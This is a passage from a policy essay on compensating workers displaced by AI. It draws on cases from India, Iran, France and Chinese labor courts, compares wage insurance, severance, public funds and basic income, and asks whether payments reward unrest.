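In *Non-Technical Summary*, Fetzer explains how the program could have had this effect. Before it began, a poor monsoon cut farm incomes and led to more violence. Afterward, people who lost farm work in a dry year signed up for public work, and the link between rainfall and violence disappeared. SabrangIndia quotes him as saying that conflict fell by up to 50% in the districts that depended most on rain.

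*Guns and butter?* (Khanna and Zimmermann, 2017) compared districts just above and below the cutoff for joining early and found instead that violence rose in the short run, including attacks by the police and insurgent attacks on civilians. The two findings are compatible if insurgents fight harder at first to keep a population they are about to lose, but the program did not bring calm within a few months.

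An armed insurgency in poor villages is very different from a march by unemployed accountants, but the program's design is still relevant. Laborers didn't have to prove why they needed work, so they could get help in the same season they lost their income. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers had to wait for an investigation into why they had lost their jobs.

### Paying first: Iran in 2010 and 2019

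Iran has raised fuel prices with and without paying people beforehand. In December 2010 the government quadrupled the price of rationed gasoline to 4,000 rials a liter and raised many other energy prices. In the preceding weeks it had opened bank accounts for most households and deposited a little over $40 a month for each person. People could see the money but couldn't withdraw it until the new prices took effect. No large unrest followed, although Iranians had burned gas stations in 2007 when the government introduced rationing at a few hours' notice.

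In November 2019, Iran's government raised the price of gasoline again without warning. The price rose by 50% for the monthly ration of 60 liters and tripled for anything beyond it. Protests spread to more than 100 cities within days. The security forces killed at least 300 people, according to Amnesty International, and the government shut down the internet for about a week.

The government also promised compensation in 2019, to about 60 million people, and began paying it within days. But people had to trust that promise when the price rose, whereas in 2010 they could check their bank balance before paying the new price. By 2019, inflation had also destroyed most of the value of the payments that began in 2010.

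Two events in one country can't prove that compensation reduces unrest. In 2019, American sanctions had pushed Iran into a deep recession. In 2010, the government had recently crushed a protest movement and had police on the streets, so fear may have kept some people at home. But the 2010 price increase was proportionally much larger, which makes the calm harder to explain without the cash payments.

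### Why people may refuse a good deal

A government can offer people more than they lose and still fail to persuade them. Douenne and Fabre surveyed more than 3,000 people in France in early 2019, during the yellow vest protests. They described a carbon tax that would add 11 cents to a liter of gasoline and return all the revenue as €110 a year for each adult. Leaving aside heating costs, an adult would lose money only by buying more than 1,000 liters of gasoline a year.

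| French households or respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Would gain financially | 70% |
| Believed that they would gain | 14% |
| Approved of the policy | 10% |

When Douenne and Fabre told the respondents how the policy would affect them, the respondents took in bad news correctly but tended to discard good news, so their errors didn't come from being bad at arithmetic in general. People who already opposed the tax or sympathized with the yellow vests were the most likely to discard good news.

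Still, when Douenne and Fabre varied who would qualify for the payment, they estimated that becoming convinced they would gain made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. This suggests that the French government's problem was its credibility more than the amount it offered. It also fits the Iranian case, since a deposit that people can see requires less trust than a promise.

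The promise of compensation would be harder to believe in the case of AI. French drivers could look up the price of gasoline, but nobody can yet measure the gains from AI. A company or minister who says AI will make everyone richer is asking people to accept a definite loss now for a share of those gains.

Money can also be the wrong remedy. Most of the workers in Jacobs's survey valued their job mainly for something other than pay, and compensation can't give a translator her profession back. Bolet and colleagues cite research in which people considered community investment more appropriate than cash, which they were more likely to see as a bribe. The Spanish miners also took part in the negotiations, which may have been worth as much to them as some of the money.

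### What governments had done by late 2026

No large country appears to have created a compensation program specifically for workers displaced by AI. The recent American disclosure laws on AI and layoffs provide no compensation.

The clearest payments have come from Chinese courts, which have applied ordinary labor law. An employer in China that lawfully dismisses someone because circumstances have changed generally owes a month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the amount doubles:

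- lawful dismissal = monthly pay × years of service
- unlawful dismissal = 2 × monthly pay × years of service

Courts have held that adopting AI is a company's own choice, not an outside change that justifies a dismissal. 许 (2026) reports in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* that one worker won double compensation on this basis. A Hangzhou court ruled that an employer could not dismiss someone just because AI had automated the job, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Китайский суд запретил увольнять сотрудника только потому, что его работу автоматизировал ИИ*. Jumali (2026), in *AI Gantikan Pekerjaan, Perusahaan China Justru Kena Denda Rp686 Juta*, puts the award in what may be the same case at 686 million Indonesian rupiah, or about US$40,000.

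These awards give workers a public finding that a particular employer wronged them, which TAA often didn't. But each worker has to sue, and the money comes only after the case ends. The rulings don't help people without an employment contract, such as many of the drivers who compete with robotaxis, or people whom firms never hired. An employer can also avoid such a ruling by not mentioning AI. The rulings don't seem to have reassured workers much. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) links workers' vulnerability to a weak economy and to the national leadership's push for AI.

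### Four proposals for AI

Most proposals for compensating people who lose out to AI are versions of wage insurance, severance pay, a public investment fund or a basic income. They differ in how quickly they pay, whom they leave out and how much trust they require.

| Proposal | When the money arrives | Who loses out | Would people trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | With the first lower-paid job | Those with no new job, or no old one | Probably, since they can check it against their pay |
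| Severance duty | At dismissal, unless the employer fights it | Freelancers and people never hired | Yes, if the employer is solvent |
| Public fund with AI shares | After years of growth | Anyone who needs money soon | Only if politicians leave it alone |
| Basic income | At once, if it already exists | People with a good salary to replace | More each month it arrives, until someone cuts it |

**Wage insurance** pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job with lower pay. TAA included a small version for workers aged 50 and over, which covered half the gap, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that the eligible ones went back to work sooner and earned more in total. This is good evidence that wage insurance reduces hardship. But the program excluded anyone whose new job paid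 more than $50,000, so a programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing. A version for AI would need a much higher limit to cover people like her, who have worsening prospects and plenty of resources for protest.

A **severance duty** is the fastest of the four for people who lose a job outright. The United States has no national severance duty, but since 2023 New Jersey has required large employers to pay a week's wages per year of service in mass layoffs. A duty that applied only to layoffs caused by AI would give employers a reason to blame something else, so a duty covering every mass layoff would work better. By making dismissals more expensive, it might also lead firms to hire even fewer beginners.

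A **public fund** would own shares in AI companies and pay the returns to everyone. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large American companies give such a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. The idea is appealing because the payments would grow if AI companies took over more of the economy. But a $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of roughly 270 million American adults about $150 annually. Alaska's oil fund, the usual model, took six years to pay its first dividend, and state politicians now argue over the dividend's size almost every year. A fund might persuade people that they have a stake in AI, but it would start paying too late to help this year's graduates.

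A **basic income** is the only one of these that would reach those graduates quickly without asking them to prove anything. It's also by far the most expensive. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year but replace only 15% of an $80,000 salary. Iran's payments from 2010 were close to a basic income, and their decline shows that a payment has to keep up with inflation to keep people's trust.

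None of these would deal with lost status or give workers any say. For young people, it might be cheaper to guarantee jobs instead of money. European Union countries have promised since 2013 to offer unemployed young people work, training or education within four months. They have often failed to do so, and a graduate who trained as a translator may not want what is on offer. But an entry-level job would address her complaint that she can't start her career.

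The timing of compensation appears to matter as much as the choice of program. In France in 1995 and Italy in 1994, protests against budget cuts clustered around the announcement, before most people had lost anything. If AI layoffs work the same way, compensation that Congress debates after a wave of layoffs will come too late to affect whether people protest, even if it helps them afterward.

### Payments under threat

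The objection that concessions reward disruption applies to compensation as well as to slowing automation. Some evidence for it comes from the historian John Bohstedt, who has described how violence led English authorities to provide more poor relief.

Suppose the members of a group consider whether disruption would pay:

- gain from disorder = chance that it works × (payment after disorder − payment without it) − cost of taking part

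If workers expect $5,000 each after a successful riot and nothing otherwise, and think a riot has a 20% chance of working, then it's worth $1,000 to each of them before costs. If the government already pays each of them $4,000, a successful riot would add only $1,000, so rioting is worth $200. The objection that compensation rewards rioting is therefore a good reason to pay before a riot rather than to refuse compensation altogether, because people who expect nothing have the most to gain from disorder.

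A government could also try to rule out payment after disorder by announcing that it will never give in. Few people would believe it, since governments in France, Chile and Indonesia made concessions within weeks. The calculation probably describes organizers better than ordinary participants, who would get the money whether or not they joined in.

For more than a century, English counties with more relief seem to have had fewer riots. This also counts against the simplest version of the objection, because those counties should have had more riots if relief had mainly taught people that rioting would be rewarded.

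The objection to compensation is more persuasive about the second payment than the first, because a group that has already won compensation is organized, knows whom to pressure, and may come back for more. An automatic rule for setting payments would leave less to bargain over, but a well-organized profession will usually have more influence over how that rule is written than people who never managed to join the profession.
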